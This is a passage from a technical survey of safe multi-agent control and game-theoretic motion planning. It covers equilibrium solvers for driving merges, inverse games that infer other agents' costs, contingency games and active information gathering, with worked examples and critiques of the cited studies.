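Guo and colleagues try to get the guarantee without the quadratic program. At regular intervals, a learned high-level policy gives each agent a nearby position to aim for, and a fixed low-level controller steers the agent there while avoiding collisions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design that corrects the whole team's actions with one quadratic program. If no action satisfies all the constraints, the program can loosen them at a penalty.

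The new controller turns each inequality constraint $c(s)\le 0$ into an equation, $c(s)+\mu=0$, by adding a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$. The states and slacks that satisfy these equations form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller permits only motion along this surface, so the slack can't become negative and the agent stays safe.

For example, suppose a robot controls its speed along a line that ends at a wall. The slack is its distance from the wall, and the controller makes the slack change ever more slowly as it approaches zero. In the simplest version, a robot that wants to drive at speed $v$ actually drives at

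$$v\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}$$

The controller slows the vehicle to 95% of the desired speed at 3 m from the wall, 71% at 1 m and 10% at 10 cm, and the vehicle never reaches the wall. The calculation takes only matrix arithmetic. But the controller changes the action even far from danger, whereas an optimizing filter changes it only when the barrier condition requires a correction.

Real robots can't stop instantly, so the controller enlarges each safety distance by the braking distance $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed at which the two objects approach each other. For two agents, $a$ is twice the braking limit of one, since both can brake. If they approach each other at 4 m/s and each can brake at 2 m/s², the controller adds 2 m, but the agent needs 4 m if its neighbour doesn't brake. The guarantee therefore depends on both agents braking, as the braking prediction for automated vehicles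 does.

In simulated navigation tasks with lidar sensors, the method outperformed the other safe multi-agent methods that Guo and colleagues tested. Policies trained with three agents and three obstacles also had a high success rate and an almost perfect safety rate with up to 21 agents or obstacles. The low-level controller helps because it stays the same for any number of agents, and the high-level policy only has to learn where to go. The safety rate would be perfect if the safety guarantee applied in every run, so some of the simulated situations probably fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

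## Planning when agents have different goals

A cooperative team shares one reward, but drivers merging onto a motorway do not. Each wants to keep up its own speed, some want to get ahead, and nobody wants a crash. Control theorists model this as a general-sum dynamic game, in which each agent $i$ chooses its controls $u^i$ to minimize its own cost:

$$\min_{u^i} J^i(x,u^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t^1,\dots,u_t^N),\qquad h(x,u)\le 0$$

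The state $x$ covers all agents, $f$ gives the laws of motion, and $h$ contains the shared constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars. *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) models a highway merge in which a car's cost rises when other cars are ahead of it, when it departs from its target speed, and when it steers or accelerates hard. Only the first of these costs sets the drivers directly against each other, but the distance constraint links all their plans. Solvers usually look for a local generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can lower its cost by making a small permitted change to its own plan.

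### Predicting first and planning second

Many planners first predict where everyone else will go, then treat those predictions as moving obstacles. In an example from *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021), a car that plans this way finds no safe path into a crowded lane, so it slows down and waits for three cars to pass. In the same situation, a car whose planner computes everyone's motion together can account for another driver making room, and it merges with little disruption.

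Fixed predictions can also make a robot act too aggressively. In *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019), Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues warn that a car may behave unsafely if it relies on a prediction that a pedestrian will get out of the way.

In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) simulated a car trying to overtake just as a faster car moves into the same lane. A conventional planner with a short horizon pulled out in front of the faster car and forced it to brake. With a longer horizon, the same planner had to take evasive action. A game-based planner that accounted for the other driver's possible intentions stayed in its lane with either horizon. This single scenario illustrates the advantage but doesn't measure how often it arises.

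### Fixed plans and rules that react

An open-loop plan fixes every control in advance, so it depends only on the starting state and the time, whereas a feedback strategy chooses controls based on the current state. The two lead to different equilibria because they give agents different incentives to deviate. Suppose car A considers speeding up to get ahead of car B. In the open-loop game, A assumes that B will drive exactly as planned. In the feedback game, A can count on B dropping back once A is ahead.

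Hard constraints are easier to handle in open-loop games. A robot can react to events by solving the game again many times per second and carrying out only the start of each plan, which is called model predictive control. But each new plan still assumes that the other agents won't respond to a deviation.

### The iterative linear-quadratic method

Fast solvers for feedback games go back to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. A computer can directly solve a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so their method replaces the real game with a series of such games:

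1. Simulate all agents with their current rules to get a trajectory.
2. Linearize the dynamics around this trajectory, so that a small change in any state or control has a proportional effect.
3. Approximate each agent's cost near the trajectory with a quadratic function.
4. Solve the resulting game backwards from the last time step.
5. Move the rules a small way towards the solution, and repeat until they settle.

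The equations in step 4 are coupled because each agent's best rule depends on the others' rules. For a one-step example, suppose driver 1's best acceleration is $2-0.6u_2$ and driver 2's is $1-0.2u_1$, since each does better to accelerate less when the other accelerates more. Solving both equations together gives $u_1\approx 1.59$ and $u_2\approx 0.68$. A full game has such equations for every agent at every time step.

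The updated rule for agent $i$ is

$$u_i(t)=\hat u_i(t)-P_i(t)\big(x(t)-\hat x(t)\big)-\eta\,\alpha_i(t)$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat u_i$ come from the simulated trajectory. The matrix $P_i$ sets the reaction to any departure from the trajectory, and $\alpha_i$ shifts the plan itself. The step size $\eta$ may be as small as 0.01, because a full step often carries the agents to where the approximations no longer hold.

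With a single agent, the computer could check that each step lowers the cost. In a game, a step that helps one agent may harm another, so this check does not apply and the method is not guaranteed to converge. Even if it converges, the result is an equilibrium of the last approximation and need not be a local equilibrium of the original game. In practice, it usually converged. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, 14 state variables in all, in under 0.25 seconds on a laptop.

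### A price for the shared constraint

The standard linear-quadratic method has no hard constraints, so designers add a penalty to the cost when agents get too close. If the penalty is too low, the agents violate the limit, and if it is too high, the solver slows down. ALGAMES, the solver by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, adjusts the penalty as it goes. It gives each agent the function

$$L^i=J^i+(\mu^i)^\top D+\lambda^\top C+\tfrac12\sum_k \rho_k C_k^2$$

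Here $D=0$ stands for the equations of motion, $C\le 0$ for the constraints, and $\mu^i$ and $\lambda$ for their multipliers. The sum leaves out any constraint with $C_k<0$ and $\lambda_k=0$. At an equilibrium, no agent can lower its own function by a small change, so every gradient is zero. ALGAMES uses Newton's method to solve these gradient equations and the equations of motion together. Then it raises the multiplier of each violated constraint, $\lambda_k\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda_k+\rho_kC_k)$, multiplies the penalty weights $\rho_k$ by ten, and solves again.

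The multiplier $\lambda$ weights the constraint and is the same for every agent. Zhang and Tsiotras explain that sharing the multiplier selects a subset of the generalized Nash equilibria, called variational equilibria, and makes the computation tractable. For example, two robots might be allowed to approach each other at a combined speed of at most 1 m/s. Each wants to drive at 1 m/s and minimizes half the square of its shortfall. Every way of dividing the 1 m/s is a generalized equilibrium, even if one robot gets all of it, because neither robot can speed up without breaking the constraint. With a shared multiplier, the only equilibrium is the equal split, in which each robot drives at 0.5 m/s.

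If the designer multiplies the second robot's cost function by three, that robot gets 0.75 m/s under the common price and the first robot gets 0.25 m/s. The second robot's preferences haven't changed, because it still ranks its options in the same order. How much each agent gives way therefore depends on how the designer scales the costs.

On a simulated ramp merge with three cars, the ALGAMES solver took 89 milliseconds on average, compared with 197 for the linear-quadratic method. With four cars it was slower, at 860 milliseconds against 705. In a separate test with 1,000 slightly different starting positions, 99.5% of the runs converged. Failures typically began from an initial guess in which the rear car drove through the car ahead, and the solver couldn't separate the two cars.

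### Solvers in 2026

Newer solvers exploit the fact that most traffic is largely cooperative. If each agent affects the others exactly as they affect it, the equations are symmetric, and solving the game is locally like optimizing a single function. *PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) divides the equations into a symmetric part and a competitive remainder. It solves the symmetric part, which is fast, and feeds the remainder back in as a correction.

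In the two-driver example, the symmetric part replaces the effects 0.6 and 0.2 with their average, 0.4. This gives accelerations of 1.90 and 0.24. The first correction changes them to 1.67 and 0.71, and after two more they agree with the exact answer to two decimal places. The corrections converge if the competitive part is small enough relative to the symmetric part. On a scale where convergence fails at 1, the example is at 0.22. On the same scale, Zhang and colleagues measured averages of $4.3\times10^{-8}$ for highway merging and $2.2\times10^{-4}$ for car racing, so even their races were far from purely competitive.

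Newton solvers such as ALGAMES are fast but can return a wrong answer, because they look for points where the gradient is zero, and these include maxima and saddle points. An agent at such a point could lower its cost by changing its plan slightly, so the point is not an equilibrium. In *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) propose Constrained Potential Surgery, which reverses negative curvature in the symmetric part of the equations to push the search away from many of these points. With this method, slightly fewer runs converged, but more of them ended at a true local equilibrium. Zhang and Tsiotras also check the finished plan by testing whether each agent's cost curves upwards in every direction the constraints permit.

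Schweppe and Schmuck drop the multipliers and use only penalties. This makes the problem much smaller, but the solution is approximate. Their trajectories differed slightly from those of a reference solver.

| Solver | Test | Agents | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative linear-quadratic (2019) | Simulated intersection | 3 | Under 250 ms |
| ALGAMES (2021) | Simulated ramp merge | 3 | 89 ms |
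| Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) | Simulated ramp merge | 3 | 3 to 39 ms, depending on horizon |
| Constrained Potential Surgery (2026) | Miniature race cars | 6 | 120 ms on average |
| PDO-Split (2026) | Miniature race cars | 8 | Under 200 ms |

The tasks and computers differ, so the table is not a ranking. A full-sized car at 20 m/s would cover 4 m in 200 milliseconds. In the eight-car test, each car had a simpler controller that updated its steering 100 times per second to follow the latest plan.

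### Which equilibrium?

One solver planned for all eight race cars, so they all followed the same equilibrium. Drivers who plan separately may not. Suppose cars A and B reach a merge together. Going first is worth 3, going second is worth 2, both waiting is worth 0, and both going is forbidden because they would collide:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | Forbidden | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
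| A waits | A gets 2, B gets 3 | Both get 0 |

A going while B waits is a generalized Nash equilibrium, because A would lose 3 by waiting too and B isn't permitted to go. The reverse is also an equilibrium. If each car plans on the equilibrium that favours it, both go and collide, even though each has solved the game correctly and carried out its half of an equilibrium that respects the constraint. If each plans on the equilibrium that favours the other, both wait.

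The equilibrium a solver finds often depends on its first guess. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that their result varies with the agents' initial strategies. When the equilibria of a linear-quadratic game form a continuous family, ALGAMES returns the one nearest its starting point. Two cars with identical software could therefore plan on different equilibria if they started from different guesses.

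The cars can agree on an equilibrium if both use the same selection rule. Choosing the highest total payoff doesn't help here because both equilibria total 5, but a right-of-way rule would work. Some planners instead make one agent the leader, which commits first, and the other the follower. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that a leader whose cost depends only on its own motion ignores the collision constraint and leaves the follower to avoid the crash. The cars also still lack an agreed equilibrium if both consider themselves the leader.

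A safety filter can stop both cars before they collide, provided its assumptions hold. But it doesn't determine which goes first, so both might keep waiting, or repeatedly start and brake. The cars still need a rule or a signal to make progress.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Every finite game has an equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Driving adds continuous states and nonconvex constraints, so the solvers above look for local equilibria and can fail to find even those.

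Learning theorists often settle for a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. A traffic light at the merge could show green to one car, chosen at random with equal probability, and red to the other. The car with the green light earns 3 by going, and the other would crash if it went, so both obey. Each earns 2.5 on average. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it.

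These equilibria suit learning because agents can reach them without aiming for them. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by always choosing the best single action in hindsight. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, describe the classic result for one-shot games that if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

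In a Markov game, an agent that changes its policy also changes which states everyone will visit later, so the argument no longer holds. Yorulmaz and colleagues study agents that learn independently, without seeing each other's policies or sharing random numbers. Assuming that the hardest PPAD problems take roughly exponential time, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes a manageable number of policies.

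They also give an algorithm whose error after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps shrinks like $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when each episode has one step, and about 1,300 times as many when each has ten. Discounting helps because distant steps hardly count, so the learner can ignore them. The running time then becomes quasi-polynomial, which is worse than polynomial but far better than exponential.

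Agents still need the signal from a correlated equilibrium when they act. If the two cars each tossed their own coin to choose between the two merge equilibria, they would both go at the same time in a quarter of cases.

### When the dynamics are unknown

The solvers above know how every agent moves. Mavroforas and Roosta (2026), in *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function along with its own uncertainty. After each observed step, a central learner updates the model, builds a finite approximation of the game, solves it for an approximate equilibrium and hands each agent its policy. It needs only one continuous run, without resets. Their main theorem bounds the error in an agent's value:

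$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{2M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta$$

$M$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $\Delta$ the distance between the current joint policy and the one it should converge to, and $\eta$ the error in the learned dynamics. If both $\Delta$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero, the policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. With $\gamma=0.9$, the constants are $200M$ and about $127M$, while no value can exceed $10M$, so the bound is informative only when $\Delta$ and $\eta$ are both very small.

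The theorem assumes that $\Delta$ shrinks, and the merge example shows why it might not. If a small update to the model makes the solver switch from "A goes first" to "B goes first", the policies never settle, however good the model becomes. Mavroforas and Roosta leave finding procedures that ensure stability to future work. Their experiments also avoid conflicting goals, because the two or three agents share a reward.

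*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents a learning method that is guaranteed to return a result after a finite number of samples in two-player games with finitely many states. A central learner controls both players during exploration. It is given the rewards and the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. It steers towards combinations of states and actions that it has rarely tried, and keeps a set of all transition models consistent with the data. Once this set is small enough, it searches for a joint policy that is an approximate equilibrium under every model in the set.

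With high probability, the learner then either returns an approximate equilibrium or correctly certifies that no exact equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on the current state. If an exact equilibrium exists, the approximate one has nearly the best total payoff. If none exists, the learner may still return an approximate equilibrium instead of a certificate. It did so in one benchmark, returning an equilibrium in which a player hides with probability 0.999.

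The number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon and the inverse square of the tolerated error. A small traffic-merge benchmark required 6.9 million sampled trajectories, which is feasible in simulation but not on a road. He and Parker chose small games so they could check the answers against exact solutions.

### People are not equilibrium players

Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that every player rationally minimizes its cost and that the planning car has a good estimate of those costs. But human drivers misjudge gaps, look at their phones and don't choose their actions by solving coupled equations. This weakens the main advantage of strategic planning. If the planner predicts that a driver will make room because that is the driver's equilibrium move, the car may try to merge into a gap that never opens.

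One approach is to model people as boundedly rational. Commonly, a person is assumed to choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v(a)}$, where $v(a)$ is the action's value and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose car A goes first at the merge and a human in car B values waiting at 2 and a crash at −10. The human goes anyway about once in 163,000 merges if $\beta=1$, and about once in 400 if $\beta=0.5$. The model allows for mistakes, but the predicted risk depends heavily on $\beta$, which has to be estimated.

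A planner can also learn from recordings how people usually behave, then multiply those frequencies by the same exponential factor, so that its predictions depart from habit only when the stakes are high enough. The recordings also help with equilibrium selection. If drivers on the main road go first in nine out of ten recorded merges, the planner has good reason to expect that equilibrium. However, most recordings show people interacting with other people, and drivers who discover that robots always brake may stop giving way to them.

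## Inferring what other agents want

The solvers for general-sum games need every agent's cost function, but a robot on the road knows only its own. It has to infer the others' cost functions from how they move and drive safely while it is still unsure of them.

### Updating a belief

Suppose a car approaching a merge considers it 80% likely that the driver beside it will yield. The driver then does something that is four times likelier from a driver who won't yield, such as holding a steady speed. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by how likely the observation $x$ is for that type, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

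$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(x\mid\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

The products 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4 are equal, so the probability that the driver will yield falls to 50%. A second observation of the same kind lowers it to 20%.

The likelihoods $p(x\mid\theta)$ have to come from a model of behaviour. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) solves a game for each type and assumes that the person's next state follows a normal distribution around the predicted one. If the predicted speed is 8 m/s for a driver who yields and 10 m/s for one who doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a measured speed of 9.7 m/s is about four times as likely from the driver who doesn't yield. With a standard deviation of 2 m/s, which allows for less consistent driving, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and the probability of yielding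 falls only to 74%.

The rule also treats every measurement as independent evidence. If a distracted driver holds the same speed for a second, five updates, each with a likelihood ratio of four against yielding, lower the estimated probability of yielding from 80% to 0.4%, even though the driver made no decision.

A driver can yield by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) therefore splits each intention into several ways of carrying it out. The likelihood of an intention is a weighted average over these, so sudden braking still counts as evidence of yielding.

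### Recovering costs from behaviour

A short list of types can't capture some things a planner needs to know, such as a driver's preferred speed. Solving an inverse game means finding the costs that would produce the observed behaviour, assuming that the agents were playing an equilibrium. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) points out that recovering costs has an advantage over copying behaviour, because the same costs can predict what an agent will do under different dynamics or in a new environment.

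Inferring an agent's costs is difficult because several costs can explain the same behaviour. In the earlier two-driver example, driver 1's best acceleration was $2-0.6u_2$, and the equilibrium accelerations were 1.59 and 0.68. An observer who knows only that the rule has the form $a-c\,u_2$ has one equation, $a-0.68c=1.59$, for two unknowns. The true values satisfy it, but so do $a=1.59$ and $c=0$, which describe a driver who ignores the other car. The two rules give different accelerations only when driver 2's acceleration changes from 0.68. If it rises to 2, the first rule gives 0.8 for driver 1 and the second still gives 1.59. A robot that wrongly assumes the first rule may therefore expect driver 1 to make room when it won't.

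Some methods return every explanation instead of choosing one. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) characterizes the full set of costs consistent with an observed equilibrium. For a related class of games, *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) shows that this set splits into one part per player, so each player's costs can be computed independently. In practice, observers must also estimate the equilibrium from a limited number of trajectories, and *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) derives bounds on the resulting error.

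Even perfect data can't determine the scale of an agent's costs, because rescaling them doesn't change the agent's choices. In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) set the scale by fixing one cost parameter in advance. The value chosen for that parameter still matters if the planner then uses a solver with a shared multiplier, such as ALGAMES.

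The equilibrium assumption can also mislead. At a merge with two equilibria, a driver may wait only because they expect the other car to go first. An observer who assumes the equilibrium in which the driver goes first would then wrongly infer that the driver prefers to wait.

### One best guess or a full distribution

Most inverse-game methods return the costs that make the observations most likely. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a failure of this approach at a simulated intersection, where another driver either goes straight or turns left across the robot's path. Until the driver reaches the intersection, many goals fit the observed motion about equally well, so the maximum-likelihood method returns a nearly arbitrary goal, which the planner treats as certain.

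Jain and colleagues instead train neural networks to sample from the whole distribution of goals. An encoder compresses the observed trajectory into a few numbers, a decoder turns these into a possible goal, and a game solver computes the trajectory that this goal would produce. Training adjusts the networks until the computed trajectories match the observed ones, so nobody has to label the data with the drivers' true goals. After training, the networks can draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds without the solver.

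The researchers ran 1,500 trials. The table gives collision rates for those in which the other driver turned left:

| What the planner uses | Other driver arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal in the distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum-likelihood goal | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Random goal from the prior, ignoring observations | 17.83% | 7.59% |

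A collision here means that the robot came closer to the driver than it ever did when it knew the driver's goal. The maximum-likelihood planner was hardly safer than one that ignored the driver's motion. Most of the improvement came from combining the observations with a prior, which helped even the planner that used only the single most probable goal. Planning for the full distribution over goals removed the remaining collisions in the first column but slightly increased the robot's cost.

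The percentages in that column are consistent with a total of 129 trials, and a true collision rate of about 2% could still produce no collisions in that many trials. The test also favours the method, because the simulated drivers' goals came from the same distribution as the training data and their motion came from solving the same kind of game.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues added camera images and made the car's colour reveal its goal, much as a turn signal would. When the other driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate fell from 1.57% without images to zero with them.

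A full distribution can also show when the data don't contain the answer. In a highway test, one car had to match the speed of a slower car ahead, so its motion didn't reveal its preferred speed. The method returned a broad distribution close to the prior. When the rear car had room to drive at its preferred speed, the distribution narrowed around the correct value.

### Learning costs while interacting

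Bianchin and colleagues use a simpler distribution that a computer can update at every control step. They write the other agent's costs as a weighted sum of known functions, such as squares and products of the state variables. The conditions for optimal behaviour are then linear in the unknown weights, so each observation works like a data point in a linear regression. If the belief over the weights starts as a normal distribution, it remains normal, and each update needs only the previous belief and the latest observation.

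In one simulation, the learner observed the other player for 30 samples and then predicted the next six seconds. It drew 10,000 sets of weights from its belief, simulated a trajectory for each, and built an envelope around the trajectories. With 99% confidence, a new trajectory drawn from the same belief leaves this envelope with probability at most 5.31%.

That guarantee holds only under the learner's belief, so if the belief is wrong, the real agent can leave the envelope far more often. A single normal distribution also poorly describes a pedestrian who will go either left or right, because its most likely value may lie in the middle.

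### When the true type is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, even if none is true. Take the planner that predicts 8 m/s for a driver who yields and 10 m/s for one who doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and suppose a reckless driver drives past at 14 m/s. This speed is about 22,000 times more likely under the second hypothesis, so the planner becomes 99.98% sure that the driver is an ordinary one who won't yield, and its prediction is still 4 m/s too low.

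The belief alone gives no warning, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A planner could also check how likely the observation was under the best hypothesis, and here a speed four standard deviations from the prediction should raise an alarm. The planner then needs a cautious fallback, such as a worst-case safety filter. Peters and colleagues assume that a suitable list of hypotheses is given and leave discovering new ones automatically to future work.

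Learned priors have the same weakness. In another test by Jain and colleagues, a height limit barred trucks from turning left, and the networks learned to predict that any truck would go straight. This avoided unnecessary steering, but a truck driver who ignored the limit would behave unlike any truck in the training data.

### Contingency games

A planner that has a belief must still decide how to act on it. Committing to the likeliest type is dangerous if that type is wrong, and preparing a single plan that suits every type can bring the robot to a halt. A contingency game allows the robot to postpone the choice. In the version by Peters and colleagues, it works as follows:

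1. The robot lists the hypotheses $\theta$ about the other agent, with a belief $b(\theta)$ over them.
2. It estimates a branching time $t_b$, when it expects to know which hypothesis is true.
3. It solves a joint game with one copy of the other agent for each hypothesis. Each copy has its own costs and responds to the robot's plan for that hypothesis.
4. The robot's plans must contain identical controls before $t_b$ and may differ afterwards.
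5. The robot carries out the first control, observes the response, updates its belief and solves the game again.

The robot's part of the game is

$$\min\ \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,J^R(z^R_\theta,z^H_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_\theta(z^R_\theta,z^H_\theta)\ge 0\ \text{ for every }\theta$$

together with the requirement of identical early controls. Here $z^R_\theta$ and $z^H_\theta$ are the trajectories of the robot and the human under hypothesis $\theta$. The belief weights the costs but not the constraints, so an unlikely type has little influence on comfort and full influence on collision avoidance.

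Suppose a car has three options as it approaches another driver:

| Option | Cost if the driver yields | Cost if the driver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | Collision |
| Ease off for a second, then decide | 1 | 4 |
| Stop and wait | 6 | 6 |

A planner that commits to the most likely type keeps going whenever it estimates that the driver will probably yield. A planner that assumes it will learn nothing more can't use the middle option, so it stops. The contingency planner eases off, with an expected cost of 2.5 if both types are equally likely.

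The branching time controls this behaviour. If it is at the start, the plans share no controls and the robot has to pick one at once. If it is at the end of the horizon, the robot has a single plan for all hypotheses. To estimate the branching time, Peters and colleagues assume that the human follows each predicted trajectory in turn, and calculate when the robot would become nearly certain of the corresponding hypothesis. They use the longest of these times.

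Simulations tested the method on encounters with a jaywalking pedestrian and on highway overtaking. All the planners that considered every hypothesis failed in fewer than 1% of runs, and those that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. The contingency planner also had lower costs than a planner that assumed its uncertainty would never fall. A version given the true branching time did even better, so a more accurate estimate of that time would help.

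The constraints hold along the predicted trajectories but are not guaranteed in the worst case. The model also assumes that the human acts rationally and that only the robot is uncertain. The problem grows quickly, because four agents with two possible intentions each give 16 combinations.

### Several branching times

With a single branching time, the robot must assume that everyone's intentions become clear at once. If two pedestrians cross one behind the other, the robot may learn the first one's intention well before the second's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) arranges the plans in a tree. The plans for all four combinations of intentions share the same first stretch. When the first pedestrian's intention becomes clear, the shared plan splits into two branches, and each branch splits again when the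 second pedestrian's intention becomes clear.

Their solver handles the combinations in parallel. After each round, it compares the plans and adjusts them to agree more closely on the stretches they should share.

In 100 simulated encounters, the success rate rose from 66% with one branching time to 94% with several. Both versions faced the same starting positions, intentions and noise. Both succeeded in 62 encounters, only the new version succeeded in 32, and only the old one succeeded in 4. In the 62 shared successes, the new version also reduced the robot's cost by 15% and made its motion smoother.

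The average solving time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step. This is still more than twice the 0.2 seconds that each simulated step represents, so a real robot would need a faster solver or would have to act on old plans. In some failures, the robot stopped and found no way past the second pedestrian. In others, the solver hadn't converged and the robot violated the safety distance. Lechardoy and colleagues also note that their solver isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

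### Keeping a long-term goal

A contingency game plans only a few seconds ahead, so a robot could keep giving way and never reach its destination. Schweppe and Schmuck add an upper layer that keeps track of the task. In their example, a robot must enter region 1 of a room without ever sharing it with another robot. The other robot will leave region 1 on request, but only if the first robot asks from region 2.

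The upper layer solves a game on a graph of such situations. The solution is a strategy template that forbids some moves, allows others only finitely often, and requires the robot to keep making others if the opportunity keeps arising. Every strategy that follows the template achieves the task if the other agents behave as assumed. The lower layer turns the template into goals and barrier constraints for a contingency game, and the belief about the other robot's next move determines how the plans are blended.

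The proof covers the sequence of moves between regions. Carrying out those moves safely also depends on a solver that approximates the constraints with penalties, and some constraints apply only when the belief in the relevant situation passes a threshold. Schweppe and Schmuck ran the system on a small wheeled robot, updating its plan 20 times per second. With the contingency game, the robot predicted that the other robot was about to enter region 1 and headed for region 2 to make its request. Without the game, it drove into region 1 and broke the rule when the other robot arrived.

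### Acting to learn

In a contingency game, the robot plans for the fact that it will learn, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn sooner, as it does in dual control. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) explains that dual control is named for the two purposes an action can have, achieving the task and reducing uncertainty. For example, a car that edges towards a gap can find out whether the driver behind will make room.

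Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, express the trade-off as

$$J=J_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,J_{\text{info}}$$

where $J_{\text{info}}$ is the expected information gain with a minus sign, and $\lambda$ sets how much task cost the robot will accept for it. With $\lambda=0$, the robot still learns from what it happens to see but never goes out of its way to do so.

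Suppose a car starts with a 50% belief that another driver is the yielding type, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, both types behave alike, so it gains no information. If it edges over, a yielding driver slows down with probability 0.8 and an unyielding one with probability 0.2. The belief that the driver is the yielding type then rises to 80% if the driver slows down and falls to 20% otherwise. Either result leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. If edging over adds 0.2 to the task cost, it is worthwhile when $\lambda$, the weight on information gain, is above about 0.72.

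The weight $\lambda$ is a shortcut that avoids calculating the exact value of information. In exact dual control, information has value only insofar as it improves decisions, so learning a driver's type would be worth nothing if the car were going to brake anyway. Calculating that value requires predicting how every possible observation would change all later beliefs and actions.

Palafox and colleagues tested their cost in simulated chases, where the fleeing agent had to learn the pursuer's hidden costs. Giving more weight to information made the agent's estimates more accurate and improved its predictions of unseen motion. In one chase, an agent that only tried to escape also learned more than one that moved at random, possibly because fleeing provoked informative responses. The learner always knew the correct form of the pursuer's decision rule and had to estimate only its parameters.

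Chakravarty and colleagues tested probing in traffic. Their planner chooses actions that are expected to reduce uncertainty about the other driver and encourage cooperation. It also limits the average cost of the worst 5% of simulated outcomes, so that it doesn't take large risks to learn something. They ran each planner 500 times in each scenario:

| Planner | Merging success | Average time to merge | Intersection success |
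|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probing method | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% |
| Risk-aware planning without probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% |
| Probing with several predicted motions | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% |

Probing alone doesn't explain the result, since one of the probing methods did worst. The new planner also differs in its beliefs, its risk limit and its attempts to influence the driver, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The simulated drivers reacted predictably to each probe, but real drivers might not. In dense, fast traffic, the planner sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

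The robot's influence on other agents also makes it harder to infer what they want. If a driver brakes because the robot has pushed into the gap, the braking doesn't show that the driver had intended to yield.

### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, the robot has been uncertain about the other agent, but not the other way around. Real drivers are uncertain about each other, which brings back the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs.

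The interactive POMDP, introduced by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, is one way to organize an agent's beliefs about other agents. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a single agent that can't see the full state.) *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) arranges these beliefs in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, such as the size of a gap. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about the other agent's level-0 beliefs and goals. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on.

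If each level has $M$ candidate models of the other agent, solving the problem at level $l$ takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is 1,000 POMDPs. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. Over an infinite horizon it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

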